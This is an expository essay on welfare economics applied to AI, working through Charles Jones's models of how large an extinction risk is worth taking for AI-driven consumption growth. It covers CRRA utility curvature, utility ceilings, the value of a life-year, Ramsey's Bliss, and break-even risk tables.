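# Bounded utility under constant relative risk aversion and the extinction risk worth taking for AI-driven growth

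## Utility, curvature and the choice between growth and survival

Artificial intelligence might make people far richer than they are today, but a substantial number of the researchers who build it warn that it might also kill everyone. If both outcomes are possible, a society that goes ahead with AI is gambling, and the question is how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for higher consumption, meaning all the goods and services that people use.

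Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, modelled when people should continue the rapid progress of AI and when they should stop in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He put the benefits and the dangers into one model because he thinks an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. His answers depend heavily on the formula that turns consumption into well-being, and above all on whether that formula has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can raise a person above. The question matters in 2026 because explicit limits on risk are now being proposed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur, for example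 at 1 per cent a month. Choosing such a cap requires some view of what the benefits are worth.

### Weighing a gamble

Economists use a number called utility to represent how good a person's situation is. To find a gamble's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

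Jones had applied this rule to dangerous research ten years earlier. In the "Russian roulette" model of Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a person lives for a single period and has one decision to make, whether to do research. With a high probability, 1 − π, the research works and raises consumption from c to some larger amount c₁. With a small probability, π, it ends in a disaster that kills the person. Write u(c) for the utility of consuming c, and give death a utility of zero. Then:

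- expected utility of research = (1 − π) × u(c₁) + π × 0
- utility of stopping = u(c)

The person does the research if the first number is larger than the second. The choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* is essentially the same, with AI in place of the research and humanity in place of the person.

Jones measures social welfare in his models by adding up the utilities of all the people alive. Each of them gains if growth speeds up and dies if the gamble fails, so the size of the population multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The risk worth taking is therefore the same for society as for one person. A 10 per cent chance that all humans die also counts exactly as much as the certain death of a tenth of them, since either way each person faces a 10 per cent chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the extinction risk worse, and that they might therefore accept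 less risk than is optimal in his models.

### The CRRA formula and the meaning of γ

We can't calculate a number from any of this until we specify the shape of u(c). Few would dispute one property of that shape: an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as Jones remarked to Gilson (2024) in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* Economists call the extra utility from one more unit of consumption marginal utility, and write it u′(c). It falls as consumption rises, and the answer depends on how fast it falls.

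The standard assumption is that each 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ per cent, whether the person is poor or rich. Marginal utility is then u′(c) = c^(−γ), where c is consumption. The parameter γ (gamma) is called the curvature of utility because it determines how sharply the graph of utility bends as consumption grows. Some papers use θ or η instead.

When a person's consumption doubles, the marginal dollar becomes worth half as much to them at γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2, and an eighth as much at γ = 3. These differences compound as consumption grows. After a tenfold rise, the marginal dollar is worth a tenth as much as it was originally at γ = 1 and a thousandth as much at γ = 3.

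To get from marginal utility back to utility itself, one adds up the contributions of all the successive units of consumption (in the language of calculus, one integrates). The result is the formula that Jones uses:

- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1
- u(c) = ū + ln c, when γ = 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm and ū ("u-bar") is a constant. The case γ = 1 is called log utility. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. At γ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1/c, which rises with consumption because 1/c shrinks as c grows.

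The whole family bears the name CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion, because the same γ also describes how much a person dislikes risk. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time, sets out the link through the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that is exactly as good as a given gamble. Take someone who consumes $40,000 a year and faces a coin toss that will either double this or halve it. The average result is $50,000, so a person who cared only about averages would welcome the toss. The CRRA formula gives these valuations:

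| γ | Worth of the marginal dollar after consumption doubles | Guaranteed amount as good as a coin toss between $20,000 and $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | $50,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $32,000 |
| 3 | 1/8 | about $27,400 |

With log utility, the person is indifferent between taking the toss and staying put. At γ = 2, they would give up a fifth of their consumption to avoid it, and they would still give up a fifth if they started from $400,000. This risk aversion is called "constant" and "relative" because the attitude to a gamble over a given share of consumption is the same at every level of wealth.

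The same parameter affects saving. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and γ is 2, the utility of a marginal dollar falls by about 4 per cent a year, which is a reason to spend now rather than save for a richer future self. The formula is popular partly because it applies to such different choices. Hall and Jones (2007) point out in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that finance, macroeconomics and household economics all rely on it.

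### Why the constant matters when people can die

Most of those fields leave ū out, and doing so doesn't change their conclusions. Suppose a family is deciding whether to insure its house against fire. If we add 7 to the utility of every outcome, expected utility rises by 7 with or without insurance, because the probabilities sum to one in both cases, so the better choice stays the same. The constant doesn't affect saving decisions either, because a person who moves consumption from this year to next year is alive in both years and enjoys the constant in both, however much they save.

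The constant ū no longer cancels when death is possible, because the dead do not receive it. Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with pointing this out in 1988. Once a person can trade consumption against length of life, raising ū makes survival more valuable relative to consumption. In the Russian roulette comparison, the constant adds ū to the utility of stopping but only (1 − π) × ū to the expected utility of going on, so a larger ū makes the gamble less attractive.

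As an example with invented odds, suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of doubling a person's consumption and a 10 per cent chance of killing them. Let γ be 2 and measure consumption in units of what the person has today, so that utility today is ū − 1.

If ū is 2, utility today is 1. Success would raise it to 1.5, and 90 per cent of 1.5 is 1.35, so the person should accept. If ū is 7, utility today is 6. Success would raise it to 6.5, and 90 per cent of that is 5.85, so the person should refuse. The curvature, the prize and the odds are the same in both cases. An observer could not tell the two people apart by watching how they save or insure their houses, because ū affects neither.

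The choice of zero for death is only a convention. One could lower the utility of every outcome by 100, death included, and no decision would change. What carries weight is the gap between being alive and being dead, and setting death at zero lets ū express that gap. It also forces ū to be positive whenever γ is above one. The consumption term in the formula is negative in that range, so without a positive constant the formula would rate every life, however rich, as worse than death. (In the same range ū is also the ceiling on utility.)

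### The value of a life-year

Utility has no natural unit, and nobody can look up ū in a table. Jones pins it down through money, using a quantity that he writes v(c):

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator, u(c), is the utility of a year alive, with the utility of death set to zero. Dividing it by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it to dollars. Dividing again by c, a person's annual consumption in dollars, gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of that consumption. Multiplying all utilities by the same factor, such as a thousand, doesn't change the result because the factor cancels.

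Jones sets v(c) at about 6 for the United States today. He starts from the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying values life, in this sense, at $10 million. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American government agencies use figures of that order or higher when they assess safety rules. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Dividing that by consumption per person, which is around $40,000 in Jones's calculation, gives a little over 6.

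A year of life can be worth six times everything a person consumes in it because v(c) measures the year's value in marginal dollars, and the marginal dollar is the least valuable one the person spends. The first few thousand dollars pay for food and shelter, and they are worth much more than the last few thousand. If every dollar were worth the same and the constant in the utility function were zero, v(c) would be exactly 1. Jones compares the difference to consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay for something and what they actually paid.

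The value of v(c) determines ū. Substituting the CRRA formula into the definition of v(c) gives v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is not 1, and v(c) = ū + ln c when it is. If consumption is measured so that today's American average is 1, and v is set at 6 for that average, then ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. The person in the example above who refused the gamble therefore had Jones's valuation of life, while the one who accepted it valued a year of life at only one year's consumption. Jones's results also depend on the value chosen for v.

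### Growth and risk rates as assumptions

The two remaining inputs are how much faster AI would make consumption grow and how likely it is to kill everyone. Jones assumes values for both rather than forecasting them.

He assumes growth of 10 per cent a year, against the roughly 2 per cent that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. He chose this high figure to give AI "the benefit of the doubt", and his more recent work suggests that he does not expect it soon. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the steps in production that still need people, which delays the large gains. The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his view of the medium term.

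Jones tries values of 1 and 2 per cent a year for the existential risk, which he describes as "completely made up". In a 2024 survey that he cites, Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 published AI researchers to quantify this risk, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded. These answers do not settle the matter, because they are opinions about an event with no precedent.

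One of Jones's two models solves for the break-even risk, δ*, which is the probability of extinction at which going ahead with AI is exactly as good as declining. The model specifies what AI would deliver if all went well, but it doesn't need an estimate of the danger. Readers can compare their own estimate with δ*. Expected utility favours going ahead if the estimate is lower and holding back if it is higher.

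## Why utility has a ceiling when curvature exceeds one, and why log utility is the dividing line

The break-even risk from AI depends on how much utility success could add to people's lives. When γ is above one, that amount has an upper limit, however rich AI makes everyone. The limit follows from the formula for marginal utility.

### Adding up marginal utility

Measure consumption in multiples of what a person has today, so that today's consumption is 1 and marginal utility at consumption c is c^(−γ). To find how much utility the person could still gain, add up the marginal utilities of all further consumption, from 1 upwards without end. (In calculus, this is the integral of c^(−γ) from 1 to infinity.) The result is:

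- 1/(γ − 1) when γ is above one
- infinity when γ is one or less

When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling because each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before. Raising consumption from 1 to 2 adds 1/2. Raising it from 2 to 4 covers twice as much consumption, but each bit is worth only a quarter as much as the corresponding bit of the first doubling, so it adds 1/4. The next doubling adds 1/8. The total gain rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, getting ever closer to 1 but never reaching it.

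For other values of γ, each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much as the one before it. At γ = 3 this multiplier is 1/4, so the contributions shrink even faster. At γ = 1 it is 1, so every doubling adds the same amount. At γ = 0.5 it is about 1.4, so each doubling adds more than the last. The sum of endless doublings is finite only if the multiplier is below one, which requires γ above one.

Today's utility in the CRRA formula is ū − 1/(γ−1). A person can gain at most 1/(γ−1) more, so the ceiling is ū. Jones concludes that even an AI-driven singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately or within a finite time, would raise a person's utility in any year only to ū.

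Today's marginal utility is 1, so one unit of utility is what a person would gain from doubling their consumption if every extra dollar were worth as much as the first. Unlimited consumption would add one unit at γ = 2 and half a unit at γ = 3.

### How quickly people approach the ceiling

At any level of consumption c, the utility still to be gained is c^(1−γ)/(γ−1). To halve this distance, consumption has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/(γ−1)), whatever level it starts from. The factor is modest at γ = 2 or 3 and becomes enormous as γ gets close to one:

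| γ | Utility left to gain from today's consumption | Rise in consumption that halves it | Years this takes at 2 per cent growth | Years this takes at 10 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 times | 35 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 times | 70 | 15 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1,024 times | 350 | 73 |
| 1.01 | 100 | about 10^30 times | 3,500 | 730 |

Jones notes that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption rose by the same factor again, utility would rise 94 per cent of the way from its current level to the ceiling at γ = 2, but less than 3 per cent of the way at γ = 1.01. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is so far away that it would hardly affect any decision about ordinary growth.

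The halving factor also determines how much of their consumption a person would stake on a coin toss for unlimited consumption. At γ = 2, winning would add 1 to today's utility, raising it from ū − 1 to ū. Losing half of consumption would subtract 1, lowering utility to ū − 2. The person is therefore indifferent to a toss that risks half of consumption, and would refuse one that risks more. The largest acceptable cut is 29 per cent at γ = 3 and 75 per cent at γ = 1.5.

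Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, considers a choice between $1 for certain and an even chance of one cent or a prize. He finds that anyone with γ above about 1.15 would keep the dollar even if the prize were all the wealth in the world, and he doubts that many people would choose this way. At γ = 1.15 the halving factor is about 100, the ratio of a dollar to a cent. Above that value, falling from a dollar to a cent reduces utility by more than any prize could raise it, because utility has a ceiling.

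### Log utility as the limiting case

The CRRA formula doesn't work at γ = 1, because c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) then has zero in the denominator. It also behaves badly nearby: as γ falls towards one, the expression heads to minus infinity for every level of consumption. Subtracting a constant solves both problems. The adjusted expression is

(c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

Utility can be written as (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero at today's consumption, c = 1, for every γ. Subtracting the 1 only shifts utility by a constant, which ū can absorb. As γ approaches one, this expression approaches ln c, because c^(1−γ) equals e^((1−γ) ln c), which is approximately 1 + (1−γ) ln c when the exponent is small. The utility gained from doubling today's consumption rises from 0.500 at γ = 2 to 0.586 at γ = 1.5, 0.670 at γ = 1.1 and 0.691 at γ = 1.01, approaching the 0.693 that log utility gives.

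Log utility has no ceiling, even though its marginal utility, 1/c, also falls towards zero. When consumption doubles from c to 2c, each of the c extra units adds at least 1/(2c), so together they add at least half a unit of utility. This is true of every doubling, because although each extra dollar is worth less than the last, each doubling adds enough dollars to make up for the loss. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... behaves the same way, growing past any number even though its terms shrink towards zero.

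Log utility grows very slowly, however. With Jones's valuation of life, today's log utility is 6. Raising it to 12 would take a 400-fold increase in consumption, and raising it to 18 would take another 400-fold increase.

The change from "ceiling" to "no ceiling" is sudden, but it shows up only when consumption is infinite. The next table gives the utility gained as consumption rises from today's level:

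| γ | Consumption doubles | Consumption rises 1,000-fold | Consumption becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 9.95 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 7.15 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.91 | infinite |
| 1.01 | 0.69 | 6.67 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 4.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

The utility gain from a doubling or a thousandfold rise in consumption changes gradually as γ passes through one. The approximation by ln c holds as long as (γ−1) × ln c is small. At γ = 1.01, this product is only 0.07 after a thousandfold rise, and it reaches 1 when consumption has grown by a factor of about 10^43. Whether γ is 0.99 or 1.01 therefore barely matters for a decision about finite growth.

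Jones uses γ = 1.01 as a near-log case in the model where he considers singularities. When AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year, this case gives much the same answer as log utility would. When AI brings a singularity, the gain in utility is infinite under log utility but finite, though very large, at γ = 1.01, so the break-even risk at γ = 1.01 stays below 100 per cent.

### What happens near zero consumption

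Curvature also determines what happens to utility as consumption shrinks to nothing, and here the pattern reverses:

| γ | Utility as consumption falls to zero | Utility as consumption grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | falls to a finite floor | rises without limit |
| One (log utility) | falls without limit | rises without limit |
| Above one | falls without limit | rises to a finite ceiling |

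Changing ū moves the whole curve up or down but cannot create a floor or remove a ceiling. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) omits the constant from the formula for γ above one, so utility rises from minus infinity towards a ceiling of zero.

No value of γ gives utility both a floor and a ceiling, and each missing limit leads to strange choices. Levy explains that a person whose utility has no ceiling would give up a certain $100 million for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize. A person whose utility has no floor would prefer a certain cent to a gamble with equal chances of $100 million and an amount close enough to zero. Levy adds that economists can often ignore these cases because the amounts involved may be larger than all the wealth in the world or smaller than a cent.

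When γ is one or more, utility has no lower bound, which matters for how death is modeled. Treating extinction as zero consumption, on the grounds that the dead consume nothing, would make it infinitely bad. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then be enough to reject AI, because the expected loss would still be infinite. The same reasoning would reject every alternative, since each carries some chance of death. All options would have an expected utility of minus infinity, so a society couldn't use expected utility to rank them.

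Jones avoids this by treating death as a separate state with a utility of zero. But the curve is still steep for the living at low consumption, which produces an implausible result for the very poor. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, the formula makes life worse than death. At γ = 3 this happens below about $11,000, and with log utility only below about $100. Jones puts modern American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations. At a fiftieth of American consumption, the formula with γ = 2 gives a utility of 7 − 50, or −43. Very few people would accept that the world's poorest have lives worse than death, so a formula fitted to Americans shouldn't be trusted at such low consumption.

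The formula's failure at low consumption does not undermine the ceiling, because economists can change the low end of the curve without changing the high end. *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen, 2009) shows how. Macroeconomists like the CRRA formula, but dynamic programming, their standard method for solving problems over time, assumes that utility has both a floor and a ceiling. Suen picks a low level of consumption and keeps γ constant above it. Below it, he lets curvature decline in a straight line to some value between zero and one at zero consumption. The new function has a floor and matches the old one everywhere above the chosen level, which can be as low as one likes. The distance from today's utility to the ceiling stays the same as long as the chosen level is below today's consumption.

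### When curvature changes with consumption

γ may not be the same for a billionaire as for a bus driver. If γ varies with consumption, whether utility has a ceiling depends only on how γ behaves at high consumption.

Suppose that above some consumption level x, curvature never drops below a fixed number g greater than one, such as 1.2. Marginal utility then falls at least as fast as c^(−g) beyond x. Utility can rise by at most x × u′(x)/(g−1) above its level at x, so it has a ceiling. If curvature is one or less everywhere beyond x, marginal utility falls no faster than 1/c, and utility has no ceiling. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, trace conditions of this kind to a 1965 book by Kenneth Arrow, who used them to argue that curvature rises with wealth. They cite Suen for the derivations.

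The fixed margin above one matters, but Suen states his result without it, claiming that utility has a ceiling whenever curvature is above one at all high levels of consumption. His proof wrongly assumes that curvature must then stay above some fixed number greater than one. Curvature can keep falling towards one without ever reaching it. Two examples, both for consumption above e (about 2.7), show what can happen in that case.

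In the first, marginal utility is 1/(c ln c). Its curvature is 1 + 1/ln c, which is above one at every level of consumption. Adding up the marginal utilities gives a utility of ln ln c. This rises very slowly, reaching 2 when consumption is about 1,600, 3 at about 500 million, and 5 at around 10^64. But it eventually passes every number, so there is no ceiling, and Suen's claim fails.

In the second example, marginal utility is 1/(c (ln c)²), which falls slightly faster. Curvature is 1 + 2/ln c, which also falls towards one. Utility is −1/ln c, which rises towards a ceiling of zero. Halving the remaining distance to the ceiling requires squaring consumption, whereas under CRRA it requires only multiplying consumption by a fixed factor. Keeping curvature a fixed margin above one is therefore sufficient for a ceiling but not necessary. The example also contradicts Suen's corollary that utility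 has no ceiling when curvature tends to exactly one.

If we write z for ln c, adding up 1/(c (ln c)^p) over consumption is the same as adding up 1/z^p over z. As with c^(−γ) in the original derivation, the total is finite when the exponent, here p, is above one and infinite otherwise. Utility with curvature 1 + p/ln c therefore has a ceiling only when p is above one.

Whether utility has a ceiling in this strict sense can matter less than it seems. If a person's curvature is 2 until consumption reaches a million times today's level, and 1 from there on, their utility has no ceiling. Yet they gain almost exactly one unit of utility by the time they reach the millionfold level, and every doubling after that adds less than a millionth of a unit. Gaining one more whole unit would require multiplying their consumption by a number with more than 400,000 digits. If curvature is instead 1 up to the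 millionfold level and 2 beyond it, utility has a ceiling 14.8 units above today's level, but the person behaves exactly like someone with log utility over any growth we could foresee.

For finite growth, the gain in utility depends on curvature over the range of consumption that people would pass through. In a model where consumption becomes infinite, whether the gain is finite depends on curvature at extremely high consumption, where nobody can observe how people behave. Using one constant γ for all levels of consumption determines by assumption whether the gain is finite.

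### Ramsey's Bliss

Ceilings on utility appeared in economic growth theory long before anyone applied them to AI. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He weighted all generations equally, calling it "ethically indefensible" to give later ones less weight. A community that lives forever can then accumulate infinite enjoyment under many different plans, so comparing totals does not show which plan is best.

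Ramsey's solution was to assume a maximum obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and add up how far the community falls short of it over all future time. If the community approaches Bliss quickly enough, this total is finite, and the best plan minimizes it.

Ramsey argued for the ceiling by considering what might happen as a community accumulates capital, rather than deriving it from the curvature of utility. Extra capital might at some point stop raising income or leisure, or people might reach the highest enjoyment they could conceive of and have no use for more. Enjoyment might also keep rising forever towards a finite limit, as it does in the CRRA formula with γ above one. He dismissed the remaining possibility, that enjoyment rises to infinity, saying that economic causes alone could not produce it. Someone with log utility would disagree, and Ramsey gave no further argument.

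An illustrative table in Ramsey assigns a utility of 5 to a family income of £500 a year, 6 to £1,000, 7 to £2,000 and 8 to £5,000, where utility reaches its maximum, called Bliss. From £500 to £2,000, each doubling of income adds one unit of utility, as it would with log utility. But the family reaches the ceiling at a finite income, whereas under the CRRA formula with curvature above one it would get closer without reaching it.

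Ramsey's rule for saving is that the amount saved, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple explanation. Saving a pound less this year delays the whole approach to Bliss by a fraction of a year, and the pleasure of spending the pound should equal the enjoyment lost through that delay. In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 should spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives a utility of 3, which is 5 short of Bliss. At that level, an extra pound of spending adds about 1/60 of a unit of utility, and 300 times 1/60 is 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

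He also worked out the case where curvature is constant and above one. The distance to the ceiling is then c^(1−γ)/(γ−1), as before, and under his rule saving × c^(−γ) should equal that distance. Saving is therefore c/(γ−1), or a share 1/γ of income in an economy whose only income is a constant rate of return on its capital. A community with γ = 2 should save half its income, and one with γ = 3 should save a third. As γ falls towards one, the distance to the ceiling grows without limit and the share approaches the whole of income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies a version of the formula with discounting to values that climate economists have used, assuming a 5 per cent return on investment. William Cline's choice of γ = 1.5 with no discounting implies saving 67 per cent of output. Nicholas Stern's choice of log utility with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year implies saving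 98 per cent, which the encyclopedia calls outlandish.

In 1965 Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed a way to do without Bliss. They compared the running totals of utility under two plans and preferred the plan whose total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This works in more cases, including some where the infinite sums don't converge.

Ramsey used the ceiling for a different purpose from Jones, since his community is certain to live forever and never has to risk its survival to get richer. He also allowed for the ceiling to rise, writing that future inventions might lift the level of Bliss above where it now appears to be by creating new needs for people to satisfy. In Jones's formula, ū stays the same whatever inventions AI produces.

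## The largest extinction risk worth taking for unlimited consumption

Utility has a ceiling when γ is above one, so the gamble is not worth taking above some level of extinction risk, however much consumption it offers. That level depends on γ, the value of a life-year, and how fast people would have become richer without AI.

### A single gamble

In the simplest case, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ, or multiplies everyone's consumption by G for good. If society turns AI down, consumption stays at today's level, c₀. Each person then faces the choice in Jones's Russian roulette model, with Gc₀ as the prize. Setting (1 − δ) × u(Gc₀) equal to u(c₀) gives the break-even risk:

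δ* = 1 − u(c₀)/u(Gc₀)

If we measure consumption so that c₀ is 1, today's marginal utility is also 1, and today's utility is v, the value of a life-year, which Jones sets at 6. If success would add utility A, the formula becomes δ* = A/(v + A), because a person who accepts the risk could lose v for a chance to gain A.

Under log utility A is ln G, and otherwise it is (1 − G^(1−γ))/(γ−1). When γ is above one and G grows without limit, A approaches 1/(γ−1). The break-even risk then approaches its highest possible value, the risk cap:

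risk cap = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v)

At γ = 2, for example, people risk losing 6 units of utility for a chance to gain 1. They break even when survival is six times as likely as extinction, so the probability of extinction is 1/7, or 14.3 per cent.

The next table gives the break-even risk with v = 6. The figures are arithmetic from the formula, not results that Jones published.

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
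|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 25.5% | 18.6% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 45.4% | 24.4% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 1 million | 69.7% | 55.5% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

At γ = 2 or 3, a tenfold rise in consumption already justifies almost as much risk as an infinite one. Someone with γ = 2 who would accept a 13 per cent chance of extinction to become ten times richer should refuse a 15 per cent chance even for unlimited consumption. At γ = 1.1 the cap on acceptable risk is much higher, but the acceptable risk comes near it only at levels of consumption far beyond any in economic history. For a tenfold or hundredfold gain, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.1 is closer to that under log utility than to that at γ = 1.5.

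Under log utility, a large enough increase in consumption justifies any extinction risk below 100 per cent. A 50 per cent risk is worth taking only if consumption rises at least about 400-fold. The required factor is about 3 × 10^23 for a 90 per cent risk and about 10^258 for a 99 per cent risk. For a hundredfold increase, log utility already justifies three times as much risk as γ = 2.

### Growth that would happen without AI

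The single gamble makes AI look better than it should, because it assumes that people who decline AI never get any richer. In the second of his two models, Jones compares AI with an economy that keeps growing. AI brings a one-time extinction risk, which people face at the moment they adopt it. If they survive, they enjoy faster growth forever with no further danger. (Risk that recurs every year needs a different calculation.)

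Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive at each future date. He discounts later dates at a rate of time preference ρ, but the population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m. The weight on the average person's utility therefore falls at the effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1 per cent a year each, so r is 2 per cent. In this calculation, mortality stays at 1 per cent with or without AI, because he treats longer lives as a separate benefit.

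If AI brings an immediate singularity, everyone who survives has the maximum utility, ū, from then on. Total discounted utility is then ū/r for each person alive today.

Without AI, people live below the ceiling, and the simplest way to value their future is to subtract the shortfall. Today's shortfall is 1/(γ−1). If consumption grows at a rate g₀, the shortfall shrinks at (γ−1)g₀ a year, and its weight in the total shrinks by a further r a year. A quantity that starts at x and shrinks at a constant rate s has a total of x/s over all future time. Hence:

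- welfare after a singularity = ū/r
- welfare without AI = ū/r − 1/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g₀)]

The last term is the total discounted shortfall from the ceiling. Ramsey asked his community to minimize the same total without discounting.

At the break-even risk, (1 − δ*) times the first line equals the second, so δ* is the total shortfall divided by ū/r. Since ū = v + 1/(γ−1), this simplifies to Jones's formula for a singularity:

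δ* = [1/(1 + (γ−1)v)] × [1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)]

The first factor is the risk cap from the single gamble. The second reduces that cap to account for ordinary growth, and equals 1 only if the economy would otherwise not grow. Ordinary growth would move people towards the utility ceiling anyway, so a singularity only gets them there sooner.

Jones's numbers set g₀ and r both to 2 per cent, which makes the second factor exactly 1/γ. This lowers the cap from 14.3 to 7.1 per cent at γ = 2, and from 7.7 to 2.6 per cent at γ = 3. Greater curvature therefore lowers the break-even risk in two ways. It reduces the total utility gain from unlimited consumption, and it means ordinary growth would deliver a larger share of that gain in the next few decades.

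Without this correction, the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 per cent are both low enough to justify the single gamble for unlimited consumption at γ = 2. Once we allow for ordinary growth, the gamble is still worth taking at a 5 per cent risk but not at 10 per cent. An immediate singularity is then worth a 10 per cent risk only if γ is below about 1.77, and a 5 per cent risk only if γ is below about 2.29.

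The economy might not grow at 2 per cent without AI. In his talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) observes that electricity, semiconductors and the internet never pushed American growth above its usual 2 per cent. Perhaps each of these only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

If he is right, turning AI down could mean stagnation. In the extreme case, growth stops at once without AI and continues at 2 per cent with it. The break-even risk is then 7.7 per cent at γ = 2, slightly more than for a singularity in an economy that would otherwise have grown at 2 per cent. At γ = 3 it is 5.3 per cent, about twice the risk for the singularity. When utility is bounded, ordinary growth can be worth more to people who would otherwise have none than infinite consumption is to people who already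 expect growth.

### Why infinite consumption adds so little to 10 per cent growth

Jones also calculates the break-even risk when AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year instead of causing a singularity. Survivors still have a shortfall in that case, but it shrinks at (γ−1) × 10 per cent a year. The table below extends his calculation to other growth rates and values of γ. The figures in the last two columns for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3 are his, and the rest are calculated from the same model.

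| γ | AI brings 5% growth | AI brings 30% growth | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 17.6% | 66.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 17.2% | 63.3% | 35.0% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, going from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. We can see why by following one person's utility from year to year:

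| Years from now | 2% growth | 10% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 6.18 | 6.63 | 7.00 |
| 25 | 6.39 | 6.92 | 7.00 |
| 50 | 6.63 | 6.99 | 7.00 |
| 100 | 6.86 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

After 25 years of 10 per cent growth, people consume about 12 times as much as today, and their utility has risen more than nine-tenths of the way from today's level to its ceiling. A singularity does better only in the first few decades, and by less than one unit of utility a year.

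Total welfare over all future years, discounted at 2 per cent a year, is 325 units with ordinary growth, 341.7 with 10 per cent growth and 350 with a singularity that makes consumption infinite. Growth of 10 per cent therefore provides two-thirds of the welfare gain from infinite consumption, or 73 per cent at γ = 3. In his slides, Jones illustrates these diminishing returns by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, and that people who already live well gain more from extra years of life.

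Jones told Gilson that 10 per cent growth would be "just as good as a singularity". This is roughly true at γ = 2 or 3, but not near log utility, where the upper bound on utility is much higher. At γ = 1.01, 10 per cent growth provides less than 4 per cent of the extra welfare that a singularity would, and the acceptable risk is 35.0 per cent for 10 per cent growth but 93.4 per cent for infinite consumption.

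At γ = 1 or below, the acceptable risk of a singularity is 100 per cent in this model, as in the single gamble, because any chance of survival multiplied by infinite welfare exceeds the finite welfare of an economy without AI. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above one. People who dislike this conclusion have a reason to distrust a formula that implies they should accept near-certain extinction, though their dislike does not prove that their utility has a ceiling.

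The break-even risk is lower if the singularity comes later. If people face the extinction risk today but consumption becomes infinite only after 30 years of ordinary 2 per cent growth, the break-even risk at γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 2.3 per cent. By then, ordinary growth would have closed almost half the gap between today's utility and its upper bound, and discounting reduces the value of closing the rest. A technology that made people only ten times richer this year would justify a larger risk.

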